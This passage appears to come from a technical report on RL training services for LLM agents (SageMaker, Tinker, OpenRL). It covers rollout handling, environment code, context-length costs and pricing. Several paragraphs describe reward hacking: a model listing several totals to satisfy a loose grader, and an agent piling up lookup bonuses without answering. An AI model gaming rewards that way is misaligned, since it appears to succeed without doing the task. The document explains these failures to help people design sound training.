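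Splitting a rollout into several samples can also give it too much weight in the update. If the trainer averages the loss over samples, a rollout split into three counts three times as much as one left whole. Agent Lightning averages the loss over all the tokens in a rollout and then over rollouts, so each rollout has the same weight.

He and colleagues tested these choices on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. With advantages calculated over samples, the coding agent's best validation score was 35.0%. Calculating them over rollouts instead lowered it to 33.1%, but doing that and giving every rollout equal weight raised it to 38.2%. The reasoning for the two corrections is stronger than this evidence, because the first correction alone lowered the score and, with about 400 test tasks, gaps of two or three points could be partly chance. The experiment does show that training through intercepted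 calls works. With an existing agent harness, the final version raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 41.8% to 56.4%.

SageMaker has the same problem, but AWS says less about its solution. It mentions "sequence-extension training" for long rollouts, which presumably means merging calls whose prompts extend one another. The service also logs the average number of training samples per rollout. If an agent never summarises or delegates, this number should be near 1, and a higher value suggests that text is changing between calls. AWS does not say whether SageMaker calculates advantages over rollouts or samples.

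### Using the same agent with self-managed training

Customers can also run the training themselves with the same kind of agent. AWS's *AgentCore RL Toolkit* connects an agent on AgentCore to a trainer the customer chooses, such as verl, rllm or slime. The agent needs a decorator and a new model address, much as on SageMaker. A gateway records the token IDs and probabilities while the agent still exchanges ordinary messages, and each rollout runs in its own small virtual machine. The customer provides the model and the GPUs for training. The trainer probably also determines how calls are merged and advantages are calculated, so the same agent could learn differently under slime than under verl.

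AWS also offers a self-managed option for training its Nova models on HyperPod, a service for renting clusters of GPU machines. AWS's *Deploying Multi-Turn RL Infrastructure for Amazon Nova on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* describes training a model to play the word game Wordle. The model's guess goes through a queue to a separate program that runs the game, and the feedback and reward return through another queue, while a database tracks each conversation. The training machines then apply GRPO updates.

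The customer pays for the machines by the hour, whether or not they are training. AWS puts the cost at about $786 to $1,180 an hour. Those are the prices of eight and twelve machines at about $98 each, but the minimum set-up has ten, so the lowest cost would be closer to $980 if AWS charges for them all. AWS expects the Wordle model to level off within 50 to 100 steps but does not say how long a step takes. Every ten hours would cost roughly $8,000 to $12,000, plus a subscription to Nova Forge, AWS's programme for customising Nova.

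For this money, the customer gets options that the serverless version lacks. HyperPod can train Nova Micro and Nova Pro as well as the Lite models, and it can update all of a model's weights instead of only an adapter. The customer also chooses the number of machines and how the environment runs. But the customer still can't obtain the trained weights, because AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* specifies that checkpoints go into AWS-managed storage. A customer who wants to own the weights is better off training an adapter for one of SageMaker's open models, or training an open model with the AgentCore toolkit.

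## How do Tinker and similar services let users write the environment and the training loop?

SageMaker's customers bring their own agent and choose from a set of training methods, but AWS runs the training procedure. With Tinker, users run the procedure themselves. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation*, they write a simple loop, including the environment and the loss, and run it on an ordinary computer without a GPU, while Thinking Machines does the heavy computation on its own GPUs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the service became generally available on 12 December 2025.

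### Four calls to the service

A program that trains an agent on Tinker relies on four calls:

| Call | What Tinker does |
|---|---|
| `sample` | Continues a prompt with the policy model and returns the new tokens and their probabilities |
| `forward_backward` | Computes the loss and its gradients on data the program sends |
| `optim_step` | Updates the adapter's weights using those gradients |
| `save_weights_and_get_sampling_client` | Makes the updated weights available for sampling |

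A simplified version of the loop in Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 05* looks like this:

```
trainer = create_lora_training_client(base_model="Qwen/Qwen3.5-4B", rank=32)

for i in range(len(dataset)):
    policy = trainer.save_weights_and_get_sampling_client()
    groups = [run_group(task, policy) for task in dataset.get_batch(i)]
    advantages = compute_advantages(groups)
    data = assemble_training_data(groups, advantages)
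    trainer.forward_backward(data, loss_fn="importance_sampling")
    trainer.optim_step(learning_rate=0.0005)
```

The function `run_group` runs several rollouts of one task and calls `sample` once per turn. The functions that compute advantages and assemble the data run on the user's machine, and the user can edit or replace them. They come from the Tinker Cookbook, a public library of training code that Thinking Machines maintains alongside the basic client.

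The cookbook leaves out standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but a user can add it in one line. The program can also drop groups whose attempts all earned the same reward before sending anything. In Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 06*, which runs three attempts at each of two tasks per step, this was true of both groups in two of the four steps, so the loop skipped those updates. Because the loop is an ordinary program, the user can also switch to harder tickets or a stricter grader between steps, whereas SageMaker requires a new job for either change.

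The training data contains each token's ID, its advantage, and the probability recorded when the model wrote it. The tutorial also builds a loss mask but removes it before sending the data to Tinker. Tokens from the environment presumably get an advantage of 0 instead, which would have the same effect.

### Env, StepResult and the classes around them

The cookbook represents an environment as an object of the class `Env`, which has two methods. `initial_observation` returns the first prompt and a stop condition, which determines where the model's output ends. `step` takes the tokens the model wrote, carries out whatever they request, and returns a `StepResult`. According to Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.rl.Env*, the program uses each `Env` for one rollout and then discards it, so each attempt can have its own copy of the order data.

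A `StepResult` has six fields, which Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.rl.StepResult* defines as follows (the cookbook calls a rollout an episode):

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `reward` | The reward for this turn |
| `episode_done` | Whether the rollout has ended |
| `next_observation` | The prompt for the model's next output |
| `next_stop_condition` | Where that output should end |
| `metrics` | Numbers for the training logs, such as timings |
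| `logs` | Diagnostic details for debugging |

Each turn has its own reward, but by default the cookbook adds up the rewards in a rollout and computes one advantage from the total. A user who wants a separate advantage for each turn, as in SageMaker's per-turn method, has to write that calculation.

An `EnvGroupBuilder` creates the group through its `make_envs` method, which returns a new `Env` for each rollout of a task. Its optional `compute_group_rewards` method runs after all the rollouts have finished and can read every trajectory in the group. According to Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.rl.EnvGroupBuilder*, this lets a judge model compare rollouts in pairs, which helps when it is easier to tell which of two replies is better than to score either one. The tasks come from an `RLDataset`, whose `get_batch` method returns a list of group builders, one per task.

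`Env` works with token IDs, although most programmers would find it easier to write an environment that exchanges messages. Thinking Machines' *RL Environments* explains that the training code needs the exact tokens the model sampled. SageMaker and Agent Lightning record those tokens without involving the agent, but on Tinker the tokens pass through the user's code.

A renderer turns a list of messages into tokens and turns the model's tokens back into a message. Each family of models has its own way of marking who wrote a message and where a tool call begins, so the renderer must use the right format for the model.

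### A database agent in thirty lines

Suppose a company wants an agent that answers questions about orders, and one of the training questions is "How much have we charged in total for order 4417?" The agent has one tool, which looks up an order. It gets a reward only at the end, for the right total. The environment could look like this, in slightly simplified Python:

```python
class OrderEnv(Env):
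    def __init__(self, messages, answer, orders, renderer):
        self.messages = list(messages)     # instructions and question
        self.answer = answer               # "$120"
        self.orders = orders               # this rollout's copy of the data
        self.renderer = renderer

    def look_up(self, order_id):           # the tool
        return self.orders.get(order_id, "No such order")

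    def prompt(self):                      # messages to tokens
        return (self.renderer.build_generation_prompt(self.messages),
                self.renderer.get_stop_sequences())

    async def initial_observation(self):
        return self.prompt()

    async def step(self, action, *, extra=None):
        message, _ = self.renderer.parse_response(action)  # tokens to message
        self.messages.append(message)
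        text = get_text_content(message)

        if text.startswith("LOOKUP "):
            result = self.look_up(text[7:].strip())
            self.messages.append(tool_message(result))
            tokens, stop = self.prompt()
            return StepResult(reward=0.0, episode_done=False,
                              next_observation=tokens, next_stop_condition=stop)

        correct = text.endswith("Total: " + self.answer)
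        return StepResult(reward=float(correct), episode_done=True,
                          next_observation=ModelInput.from_ints([]),
                          next_stop_condition=[])
```

The instructions tell the model to write LOOKUP and an order number when it needs a record, and to end its answer with the total. The helper `tool_message` wraps the record as a message.

To start the rollout, the loop calls `initial_observation`, which returns the instructions and the question as, for example, 200 tokens. The loop sends these tokens to Tinker with `sample`, and the model generates 15 tokens that spell "LOOKUP 4417".

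The loop passes those 15 tokens to `step`, and the renderer turns them into text. Because the text starts with LOOKUP, the program reads the order from its own table, which lists two charges of $60. Adding the record brings the conversation to about 255 tokens, which `step` returns as the next observation, with a reward of 0 and `episode_done` set to false.

The loop calls `sample` again with the longer prompt. This time the model writes that there were two charges of $60 and ends with "Total: $120". In the second call to `step`, the text does not start with LOOKUP, so the program compares the ending with the right answer. It returns a reward of 1, an empty observation, and `episode_done` set to true. The loop then discards the `Env`.

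The loop adds the two rewards to get a total of 1, which it compares with the totals of the other attempts in the group.

A real environment would need to fix some weaknesses in this example. An agent that keeps requesting lookups would never finish, so `step` should count turns. The answer check is strict about wording, but a looser check can be worse. The sample class in the cookbook's reference gives full reward if the right answer appears anywhere in the response, so a model could earn it by listing several totals.

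The example also retokenizes the whole conversation on every turn, so an earlier output can come back as different tokens, like the "having" that Agent Lightning's developers found split in two ways. The cookbook's function for converting a trajectory can return more than one training sample, presumably for when a prompt does not begin with the previous one. Splitting a trajectory this way does not distort the advantage, which is calculated per rollout. An `Env` can avoid retokenizing by keeping the earlier tokens and appending only the new ones.

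### The tools stay in the user's program

`look_up` is an ordinary function that runs in the user's program. Each call to `sample` sends Tinker a prompt and returns tokens, and the user's program handles everything between those calls. Agent RFT required a public web address for every tool, and SageMaker requires a way to start the customer's agent. A Tinker program makes only outgoing connections, so the tool can be a local file, a database behind a firewall or a machine in a laboratory.

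The results do leave the user's network, though. The model has to read the two charges, so they go to Thinking Machines in the next prompt. A company that isn't allowed to share its order records would have to train on made-up ones or run the training itself.

Keeping the environment in the user's program also makes it easy to test. *Tutorial 06* calls `step` directly with a good and a bad answer and checks the rewards before any training starts. A user could test `OrderEnv` the same way without paying for any tokens.

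For common cases, Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.tool_use.build_agent_tool_env* describes a ready-made environment, so the user doesn't have to write `step`. The user marks ordinary Python functions as tools and supplies the opening messages and a reward function, which runs once at the end of the rollout. By default, a rollout ends after five turns, which is too few for many jobs, but the user can change the limit. A rollout also ends at the first malformed tool call, so the agent gets no practice in correcting its mistakes. The user can choose to send the model a corrective message and let it try again, as Search-R1 did.

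### Games, a search engine and other people's environments

Thinking Machines' *Multiturn Training* gives three example environments, each with a different source for the response that `step` returns. In a number-guessing game, a few lines of Python return whether the model's guess was too high or too low. In Twenty Questions, a second language model with fixed weights answers the policy model's yes-or-no questions about a hidden object. In tic-tac-toe, the policy model plays against itself, so its opponent improves along with it.

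The search recipe is closer to commercial work. Thinking Machines' *Replicating Search-R1 with Tinker* trains a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The user may not need a GPU but still runs the search database, which needs more than 160 GB of memory to perform well on a local machine. By default, the user also pays Google to convert queries into the numerical form the database uses.

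Using the same 7-billion-parameter model as the original Search-R1 paper, the recipe scored higher on all four datasets compared, for example 51.6% against the paper's 42.9% on Natural Questions. Tinker does not offer this model, so its users cannot repeat the comparison there. The recipe also differs from the paper in its loss, search database and rollout scheduling, so the scores show that the approach works on Tinker but not which change helped.

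The recipe's current default model, Qwen3.5-4B, already searches several times per question before training, taking about three turns per rollout. Weaker models need 10 to 25 training steps to learn to search at all. Thinking Machines tells users of Qwen3.5-4B to judge progress by the reward rather than the number of turns.

Users can also train on environments that other people have written. Prime Intellect, a company that builds open training tools, runs the Environments Hub, a public collection of environments written with the Verifiers library. Thinking Machines' *RL Training with Tinker + Environments Hub (Verifiers)* provides an adapter for all the text-based environments. The user installs an environment and passes its name to the training script. In a simple test where the model learns to reverse text, the reward should rise from about 0.4 to 0.6 in 32 steps.

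The adapter includes a client that accepts requests in OpenAI's API format and answers them with a model on Tinker. An existing agent could probably use this client without changing its harness, much as SageMaker's customers use Sample.

Borrowed environments can fail in ways that are hard to notice. Some penalise the model if a response has no visible reasoning section. The standard template for Qwen3 models removes these sections, so the grader may penalise a model for leaving out reasoning that it did write.

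### What the user has to keep running

AWS's managed loop starts the rollouts, collects the results and retries failures. On Tinker, the user's program does this. Thinking Machines' *Agent RL* recipe shows how much work that can involve. It trains an agent with about 60 tools on office tasks such as editing documents and spreadsheets. Listing every tool in the prompt would fill the model's context, so the agent starts with a few commands for finding tools and adds the ones it needs.

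Every rollout gets its own sandbox, an isolated container where the agent can change files without affecting anything else. The user rents the sandboxes from Modal, a cloud company. With eight tasks per step and four attempts at each, 32 sandboxes run at once, and each rollout can last up to 50 turns or an hour. A judge model from OpenAI then checks each rollout against three to eight criteria, so each step takes 96 to 256 judge calls. One training run therefore depends on three companies' services as well as the user's own program.

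This freedom also lets the recipe change the list of tools in the prompt during the rollout, which would be difficult on a service with a fixed tool list. Changing the list may have a drawback in training, however. If the tool descriptions come at the start of the prompt, adding one changes the beginning of every later prompt, and the trajectory no longer fits into a single training sample.

With this many sandboxes running, some will crash. By default, an error in one rollout cancels its whole group (Thinking Machines, *tinker_cookbook.rl.FailFast*). If each of the 32 sandboxes independently has a 2% chance of failing, 48% of steps will lose at least one group.

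The user can switch to a more lenient rule, which Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.rl.RetryOnFailure* describes. It restarts a crashed rollout in a new environment, with up to three retries by default and an optional time limit. If a rollout still fails, the program stops with an error instead of training on the rest of the group, which avoids bias because the surviving rollouts may not be typical. For instance, a time limit removes the longest attempts first, so the group's mean would be calculated from only the short ones.

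As in Microsoft's preview, retries can hide crashes that the agent caused. The user can prevent this by catching such errors inside `step` and either returning them to the model as text or giving a low reward.

To spread rollouts over several machines, the program has to send a copy of each group builder to another machine, and an open database connection cannot be copied. The builder should therefore store only the database's address and connect in `make_envs`. A `cleanup` method closes whatever `make_envs` opened, and the cookbook calls it even after a failure. The default `cleanup` does nothing, so a user who forgets to write one may keep paying for idle sandboxes.

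### Models on Tinker

Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed 23 models in November 2026, not counting three that were due for retirement on 23 October. The sizes below are total parameters, but most of the larger models use only a small part of these for each token.

| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Inkling (975 billion), Inkling 2 Small (594 billion), Inkling-Small (276 billion) |
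| Moonshot AI | Kimi-K3.1-Pro (2.8 trillion), Kimi-K2.6 (1 trillion) |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (753 billion), GLM-5.3-Flash (320 billion) |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash and V4.1-Flash-1017 (552 billion each) |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion), Nemotron-3-Super and Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL (120 billion each), Nemotron-3.5-Lightning (30 billion) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-397B, Qwen3.6-35B, Qwen3.5-35B-Base, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-4B |
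| OpenAI | GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B |

Switching an agent to a different model may require changes outside the training call. Thinking Machines told early users that they could switch models by changing a single string, which is true of the training call. But the tool instructions in the search recipe, for example, suit only Qwen models, so a user who switches to another model family has to rewrite them.

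Users have to switch models fairly often. Thinking Machines added two Qwen vision models when Tinker became generally available on 12 December 2025 and retired both on 12 June 2026, along with every Llama model on the service. The example command for the office agent still uses one of those Llama models. Tinker cannot train or run a model after it has been retired. Unlike OpenAI's customers, though, Tinker users can download what they have trained. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook* includes tools for exporting an adapter or merging it into the original model, so users can keep using an agent built on a public model after Tinker retires that model.

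### Other services and self-hosted versions

Cloud companies now offer the same division of labour. On 22 October 2026, AWS made SageMaker training sessions generally available for customers who want to write the training loop themselves instead of using the one its managed service provides. The sessions support four models, the largest with about 31 billion parameters, so customers need another service to train a very large model this way.

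Together AI, a cloud company that specialises in open models, makes the same offer for larger open models in *Together Post-Training*, which names the Qwen, GLM and Kimi families. The customer writes the loop and Together runs the infrastructure. Together also sells managed training jobs, but only for supervised fine-tuning and for learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so customers write their own loop for reinforcement learning.

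Users can also split Tinker's own half of the work between two companies. Sail's *RL fine-tuning with Tinker* shows how to train Kimi K2.6 on Tinker while Sail, an inference company, generates every rollout from the latest weights. This works because sampling and updating are separate calls. However, the two companies' systems may compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which would shift the ratios in the loss even when the rollouts are fresh.

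Other developers have copied Tinker's interface so that programs written for it can run on users' own hardware. The developers of SkyRL, an open-source training library, released a first server for such programs on 6 October 2025 and have implemented the interface in the main library since 13 February 2026. According to SkyRL's documentation, scripts will run without changes, but the documentation also lists cookbook recipes that the developers have checked, which suggests that some may need adjusting. The library's change log, NovaSky-AI's *Releases*, includes support for the Nemotron 3 and Qwen 3.5 model families, which Tinker also offers.

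On 11 June 2026, Google published a similar system, OpenRL, which *Introducing OpenRL* (Google, 2026) calls a research preview. It runs on Kubernetes, the standard software for managing programs across a cluster of machines, and users control it through Tinker's client library (GKE Labs, *OpenRL*). According to Anthony's *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* (2026), the Google team had been building an agent for Kubernetes tasks and a benchmark to grade models on them. The team wanted infrastructure engineers to be able to scale the system while researchers kept control of their experiments. By November 2026, Google had donated OpenRL to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source infrastructure.

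*OpenTinker* (Zhu and You, 2025) is another open-source system that offers agent training as a service. Its agent loop alternates between the model's output and the environment's response, and applies the usual loss mask. The loop handles both single-answer mathematics problems and the board game Gomoku.

A shared interface gives users some protection if a service closes. Like OpenAI's customers, a Tinker user could keep the tools, tasks and grader. The user could also keep the training loop and send its calls to a SkyRL or OpenRL server, if the server supports the model and the user has the hardware. The weights of Qwen3.5-4B take about 8 GB at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one GPU. Those of Kimi-K3.1-Pro take 5.6 terabytes, and few companies that rent training could run that model themselves.

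## How long can a rollout be, and what does its length cost?

The double-charge ticket takes three model outputs, but the office agent in Tinker's cookbook may take up to 50 turns. A language model keeps no state between calls, so on every turn the harness resends the whole conversation with the latest output and tool result added at the end. The prompt therefore grows with each turn, and the model processes the early parts many times.

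An agent that works for 20 turns might start with a 2,000-token prompt containing its instructions and tool descriptions. If the agent writes 500 tokens per turn and each tool result adds 1,500, the prompt grows by 2,000 tokens per turn and reaches 40,000 on the twentieth. The last output brings the conversation to 40,500 tokens, of which the model wrote only 10,000.

### What ends a rollout

Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. Thinking Machines lists windows of 32K to 256K tokens for the models on Tinker (a K is 1,024). The example agent would fill a 32K window after 16 turns, a 64K window after 32, and a 256K window after 130. Tinker offers GPT-OSS-20B only with a 32K window, so that model could not finish the 20-turn job unless the harness shortened the conversation along the way.

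Sometimes the first prompt is too long, for instance because a ticket includes a huge email thread. An environment on Tinker that enforces a token budget can then return `InitialObservationOverflow`, which Thinking Machines says ends the rollout without calling the model. Since every attempt in a group normally starts from the same prompt, the whole group would end this way and teach the model nothing. It is simpler to remove such tasks from the dataset beforehand.

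Services also cap the length of each output. On SageMaker the cap is 4,096 tokens by default and 8,192 at most. To choose a cap, AWS recommends adding it to the expected length of a tool result, multiplying by the maximum number of turns, and adding the prompt. The total should fit within the maximum sequence length with some margin. For the example agent, the total is 113,920 tokens with the default cap and 195,840 with the highest. A typical rollout uses only 40,500, because the calculation assumes that every output reaches the cap, which few agents will do. AWS's list of settings does not give the maximum sequence length, so a customer with a long task would have to ask.

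The customer's own agent sets the turn limit. AWS suggests counting the steps a person would take, multiplying by 1.5 and rounding up, so a job that takes a person 13 steps would get a limit of 20 turns. AWS offers this as a rule of thumb and reports no experiment to support it. An agent that calls several tools at once needs fewer turns than a person needs steps, while one that must search for the right document may need many more. The number of turns the untrained model takes in its successful rollouts is probably a better guide.

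SageMaker also has a time limit, which the customer can raise from ten minutes to 24 hours. The services therefore allow very long rollouts, but their published examples are far shorter. Tinker's office agent stops after 50 turns or one hour, whichever comes first. AWS's main example, an agent that follows written business procedures from the SOP-Bench benchmark, needs only eight turns of up to 2,048 tokens each.

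### Training on 430,000 tokens or 40,500

After the rollout, the trainer has a record of 20 model calls. If it trains on each call separately, it processes 430,000 tokens, of which 420,000 are prompts and 10,000 are output. If it joins the calls into a single sequence, it processes the 40,500 tokens of the conversation once. The loss mask selects the same 10,000 output tokens either way, so the extra processing adds no training data.

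The gap widens as rollouts get longer. With T turns, a first prompt of P tokens and D new tokens per turn, the prompts add up to

T × P + D × T(T − 1)/2

tokens, as Fireworks AI, a competitor of Tinker, shows in a cost comparison. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. At 40 turns, the example agent's calls contain 1.66 million tokens and the conversation 80,500, so separate training processes about 21 times as much text, compared with 11 times at 20 turns.

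SageMaker customers can check whether the service joins an agent's calls, because AWS logs the proportion of training positions that count towards the loss. For the example agent, this would be about 25% if the service joins all the calls and about 2% if it joins none.

Even as a single sequence, a longer rollout takes more computation per token, because in most language models each token draws on all the tokens before it. This is probably one reason why Tinker charges more to train the long-context versions of its models. Training Kimi-K2.6 costs $4.84 per million tokens with a 32K window and $15.40 with a 128K window, while the prices for reading prompts and generating text are the same for both.

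### When the harness rewrites the conversation

Agent Lightning joins two calls only if the second prompt starts with exactly the tokens of the first prompt and its output. Prime Intellect's trainer follows the same rule and starts a new training sample wherever the match fails.

Retokenization can cause a mismatch by accident. According to Hugging Face's *Agentic RL*, the symptoms can be as vague as an occasional spike in the loss.

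Other mismatches are deliberate. Reasoning models often write several hundred tokens of reasoning before a short tool call, and many harnesses delete the old reasoning to save space. According to Thinking Machines' *Sequence Extension*, Tinker's renderer for Qwen3 models does this by default because Alibaba trained those models that way. Each prompt then omits part of the previous turn, so the trainer has to treat each turn separately.

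Suppose 400 of the example agent's 500 output tokens per turn are reasoning. Deleting them every turn shortens the longest sequence by 19%, from 40,500 tokens to 32,900, but the trainer then has to process 354,000 tokens in total. As a compromise, Thinking Machines suggests keeping the reasoning for several turns and then deleting it all at once. If the harness does this after turn 10, the rollout becomes two samples totaling 57,000 tokens.

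A harness can also replace the history with a summary. If the model writes a 1,000-token summary after the tenth tool result and continues from the original prompt plus the summary, the rollout becomes two samples with 44,500 tokens in total.

| What the harness does with old text | Longest sequence | Tokens to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 40,500 | 40,500 |
| Writes one summary after turn 10 | 23,000 | 44,500 |
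| Deletes old reasoning once, after turn 10 | 36,500 | 57,000 |
| Deletes old reasoning every turn | 32,900 | 354,000 |

In this example, a single summary nearly halves the longest sequence and adds only 10% to the training work. Summarizing is also the only one of these methods that could let an agent continue indefinitely, since tool results accumulate even when the reasoning doesn't. But the model loses whatever the summary leaves out, such as the second of two $60 charges. A rollout split into samples also needs the corrections to advantages and weights that He and colleagues tested.

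If all the reasoning is kept, a Qwen3 model reads reasoning from earlier turns, which it did not see in its original training. Thinking Machines expects the model to adapt quickly during reinforcement learning but gives no measurements. The customer would then have to keep the reasoning in production too, or the agent would face prompts unlike those it trained on.

### What a cut-off output teaches

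Generation stops when an output reaches the length cap, often in the middle of the reasoning. If the harness treats the truncated output as the agent's answer, the grader will almost certainly give it 0. AWS warns that the model then learns to avoid the reasoning that came before the cutoff, even if that reasoning would have led to success with a higher cap.

Suppose an agent attempts a question four times. In three attempts it guesses quickly, and one guess happens to be right. In the fourth it checks the records carefully and hits the cap. Under GRPO, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +1.73, and the careful attempt gets −0.58, the same as the two wrong guesses. Over many such groups, the model would learn to write less and check less. A customer who wants a quicker agent may welcome some of this, and OpenAI's penalty for extra tool calls relied on a similar effect. But a customer who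 left the cap at its default may not notice that it is affecting the agent's behaviour.

AWS advises raising the cap if more than 5% of rollouts reach it. Rollouts with more turns are more likely to reach it, because the output of any turn can be cut off. If one output in 400 reaches the cap, about 5% of 20-turn rollouts will contain a cut-off output. SageMaker logs the longest output in each step, and AWS tells customers to watch for values that cluster at the cap. However, with 1,024 rollouts in a step, a single long output can put the maximum at the cap. To estimate the percentage, the customer would have to count the recorded trajectories that contain a cut-off output.

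On Tinker, `step` may receive the reason an output ended in its `extra` argument. The `OrderEnv` example ignores this argument, so it would grade a fragment of reasoning as a wrong final answer. A better version could tell the model that its output was cut off for length and let it continue. Prime Intellect's prompt-building software supports this by adding the marker that normally closes a turn and excluding that marker from the loss.

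The program could also exclude cut-off rollouts from the update. This avoids penalizing good reasoning that ran too long, but it also removes any pressure on the model not to ramble and biases the group towards short attempts.

The turn limit causes the same confusion, since an agent that runs out of turns gets the same 0 as one that finishes with a wrong answer. AWS therefore recommends separately tracking how many rollouts finish and how many succeed. If many don't finish, the turn limit may be too low. If nearly all finish but few succeed, more turns are unlikely to help, and AWS suggests looking at the reward instead.

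### One score for twenty decisions

Even when every rollout finishes, a single score at the end gives little information about which of the 20 turns mattered. Training can distinguish a mistake from the good turns around it only by comparing many rollouts.

If a choice on one turn raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%, it takes about ten rollouts with that choice and ten without it to distinguish the difference from chance (by two standard errors). If the choice raises the chance only from 20% to 25%, it takes about 560 of each. One decision often settles the outcome of a short task, but in a long task most decisions probably have small effects, like the 5-point increase.

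Agents also fail long tasks more often. If an agent gets each turn right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 73% of three-turn tasks but only 12% of 20-turn tasks. The share of groups of eight attempts at the same task in which every attempt gets the same score rises from 8% to 35%. The model learns nothing from those groups. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so their success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer.

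Partial credit at the end of the rollout helps with the second problem. One SOP-Bench task asks for six fields about an aircraft inspection, and the benchmark gives a point only if all six are right. For training, AWS scored each field separately, so an attempt with five correct fields scored higher than an attempt with two. Failed attempts then have different scores, so the group produces an update, although each attempt still has one score for all its turns.

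Per-turn rewards address the first problem. If a grader can check that the agent opened the right customer's account on turn 3, the model can learn to do that from a single group of rollouts, whatever happened on later turns. But a good turn is often harder to recognise than a good result, because a search that finds nothing may still have been the sensible next step.

Each turn also has to get the right credit. Suppose a lookup on turn 4 makes a correct refund possible on turn 15. If each turn is credited only with its own reward, the lookup gets nothing for the refund. A common solution credits each turn with all the rewards that follow it, but this brings back some of the noise that per-turn rewards were meant to remove. Comparing turns across a group is also difficult. By turn 15, one attempt may be about to issue the refund while another is still looking for the order, so a lower score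 on that turn may reflect an earlier mistake.

The larger risk is that the agent collects the intermediate rewards instead of doing the task. AWS warns that rewarding tool calls teaches an agent to make as many as it can, while penalising turns teaches it to answer before it has the information it needs. If every valid lookup earned 0.1 and a correct final answer earned 1, an agent that made 19 lookups and never answered would get 1.9, while one that made two lookups and answered correctly would get 1.2.

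Shrinking the bonus does not necessarily reduce its effect. Suppose four attempts all fail, after 2, 4, 6 and 8 lookups, and each lookup earns 0.01. The rewards are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. GRPO subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which is also tiny, so the attempt with the most lookups gets an advantage of +1.34, not far below the +1.73 that a single success among four would get. Without the bonus, this group would have had no effect on training. The Tinker cookbook's method only subtracts the mean, which gives the same attempt just +0.03, so it is worth checking which formula the trainer uses before adding small bonuses.

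### The price of a 20-turn rollout

Tinker charges separately for prefill (reading the prompt), sampling (generating the output) and training. The example rollout has 420,000 prefill tokens, 10,000 sampling tokens and 40,500 training tokens if it is trained as a single sequence.

Most of the prefill is text that the model has already processed. Tinker can cache the results, and it charges a fifth of the normal prefill price for cached tokens on most models and a tenth on Inkling 2 Small. At best, it charges the full price only for the first prompt and the 19 tool results, which total 30,500 tokens, and discounts the other 389,500. The table uses Thinking Machines' listed prices and assumes that the cache works perfectly. The last column shows what a step would cost if the trainer had to process each turn separately.

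| Model | Prefill | Sampling | Training | One rollout | 1,024 rollouts | 1,024 rollouts, turns trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | $0.036 | $0.010 | $0.030 | $0.076 | $77 | $371 |
| Inkling 2 Small | $0.021 | $0.010 | $0.061 | $0.092 | $94 | $692 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | $0.076 | $0.056 | $0.166 | $0.298 | $305 | $1,941 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | $0.650 | $0.250 | $1.296 | $2.196 | $2,249 | $15,012 |

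SageMaker's default step is 1,024 rollouts, and 50 steps of that size on Qwen3.8-27B would cost about $15,200 on Tinker. Tool servers, sandboxes and judge models are extra. Tinker users can save some of the training charge by dropping groups whose rollouts all have the same score, but they still pay to generate those rollouts. A model's size is a poor guide to its price. Inkling 2 Small has almost 150 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-4B but costs only about a fifth more in this example, partly because it uses 17 billion of its 594 billion parameters for each token.

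In its comparison, Fireworks AI assumes that Tinker has no cache between turns and charges full price for every prompt. That would raise the prefill cost for Qwen3.8-27B from 8 cents to 29 cents per rollout. Thinking Machines wrote in older documentation that its bills did not yet reflect cache hits, but its current price list includes a discount for them, so the comparison is out of date on this point. Fireworks rents out GPUs by the hour, so its customers pay nothing extra for cached text but do pay for idle time.

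Doubling the rollout to 40 turns more than triples its cost, to about $0.97. The conversation no longer fits the 64K version of Qwen3.8-27B, so the user has to train the 256K version at $7.46 per million tokens instead of $4.10. A step then costs about $1,000.

SageMaker also charges separately for prefill, sampling and training, at rates per million tokens. If AWS counts every prompt in full and trains on a single sequence, it would bill the example rollout for 420,000 prefill tokens, 10,000 sampling tokens and 40,500 training tokens. For a step of 1,024 rollouts, the totals are about 430 million, 10 million and 41 million tokens.

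It is unclear whether AWS counts tokens this way. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI pricing* has an entry for multi-turn training, but the explanation under it describes generating synthetic data, apparently by mistake. A customer can find out with a small trial, because SageMaker reports the billable tokens for each job. For the example agent, the total should be about 81,000 tokens per rollout if AWS counts repeated text only once, 470,500 if it counts every prompt in full, and 860,000 if it also trains on each turn separately.

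## What happens to training when tools are slow?

Long rollouts take time as well as tokens, and for part of that time the model only waits for tools. In the double-charge ticket, it requests order 4417 and cannot continue until the record arrives. One pause hardly matters, but a training step can contain thousands, and the update has to wait until enough rollouts have finished.

### Where the time goes

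A rollout can lose time to model sampling, the network trip between the service and the customer, the tool itself, sandbox start-up, and grading.

Sampling is usually the slowest part of a training step. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed the training of an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. A step without environment failures took 366 seconds on average, with 54% of that time spent generating text, 23% updating the weights and 15% starting sandboxes. Sampling time also grows faster than training time as rollouts get longer, because the model writes one token at a time but can train on a whole sequence at once. In *Libra* (2026), going from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens lengthened the rollout phase from 30 to 2,850 seconds, but the training phase only from 135 to 527.

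Network delay matters much less. Gao and colleagues kept the model and the environments in separate clusters, and each exchange between them took 0.02 seconds on average and 1.4 seconds at most. A customer's server reached over the public internet would be slower, but even 0.2 seconds per call would add only 1.6 seconds to a rollout with eight calls.

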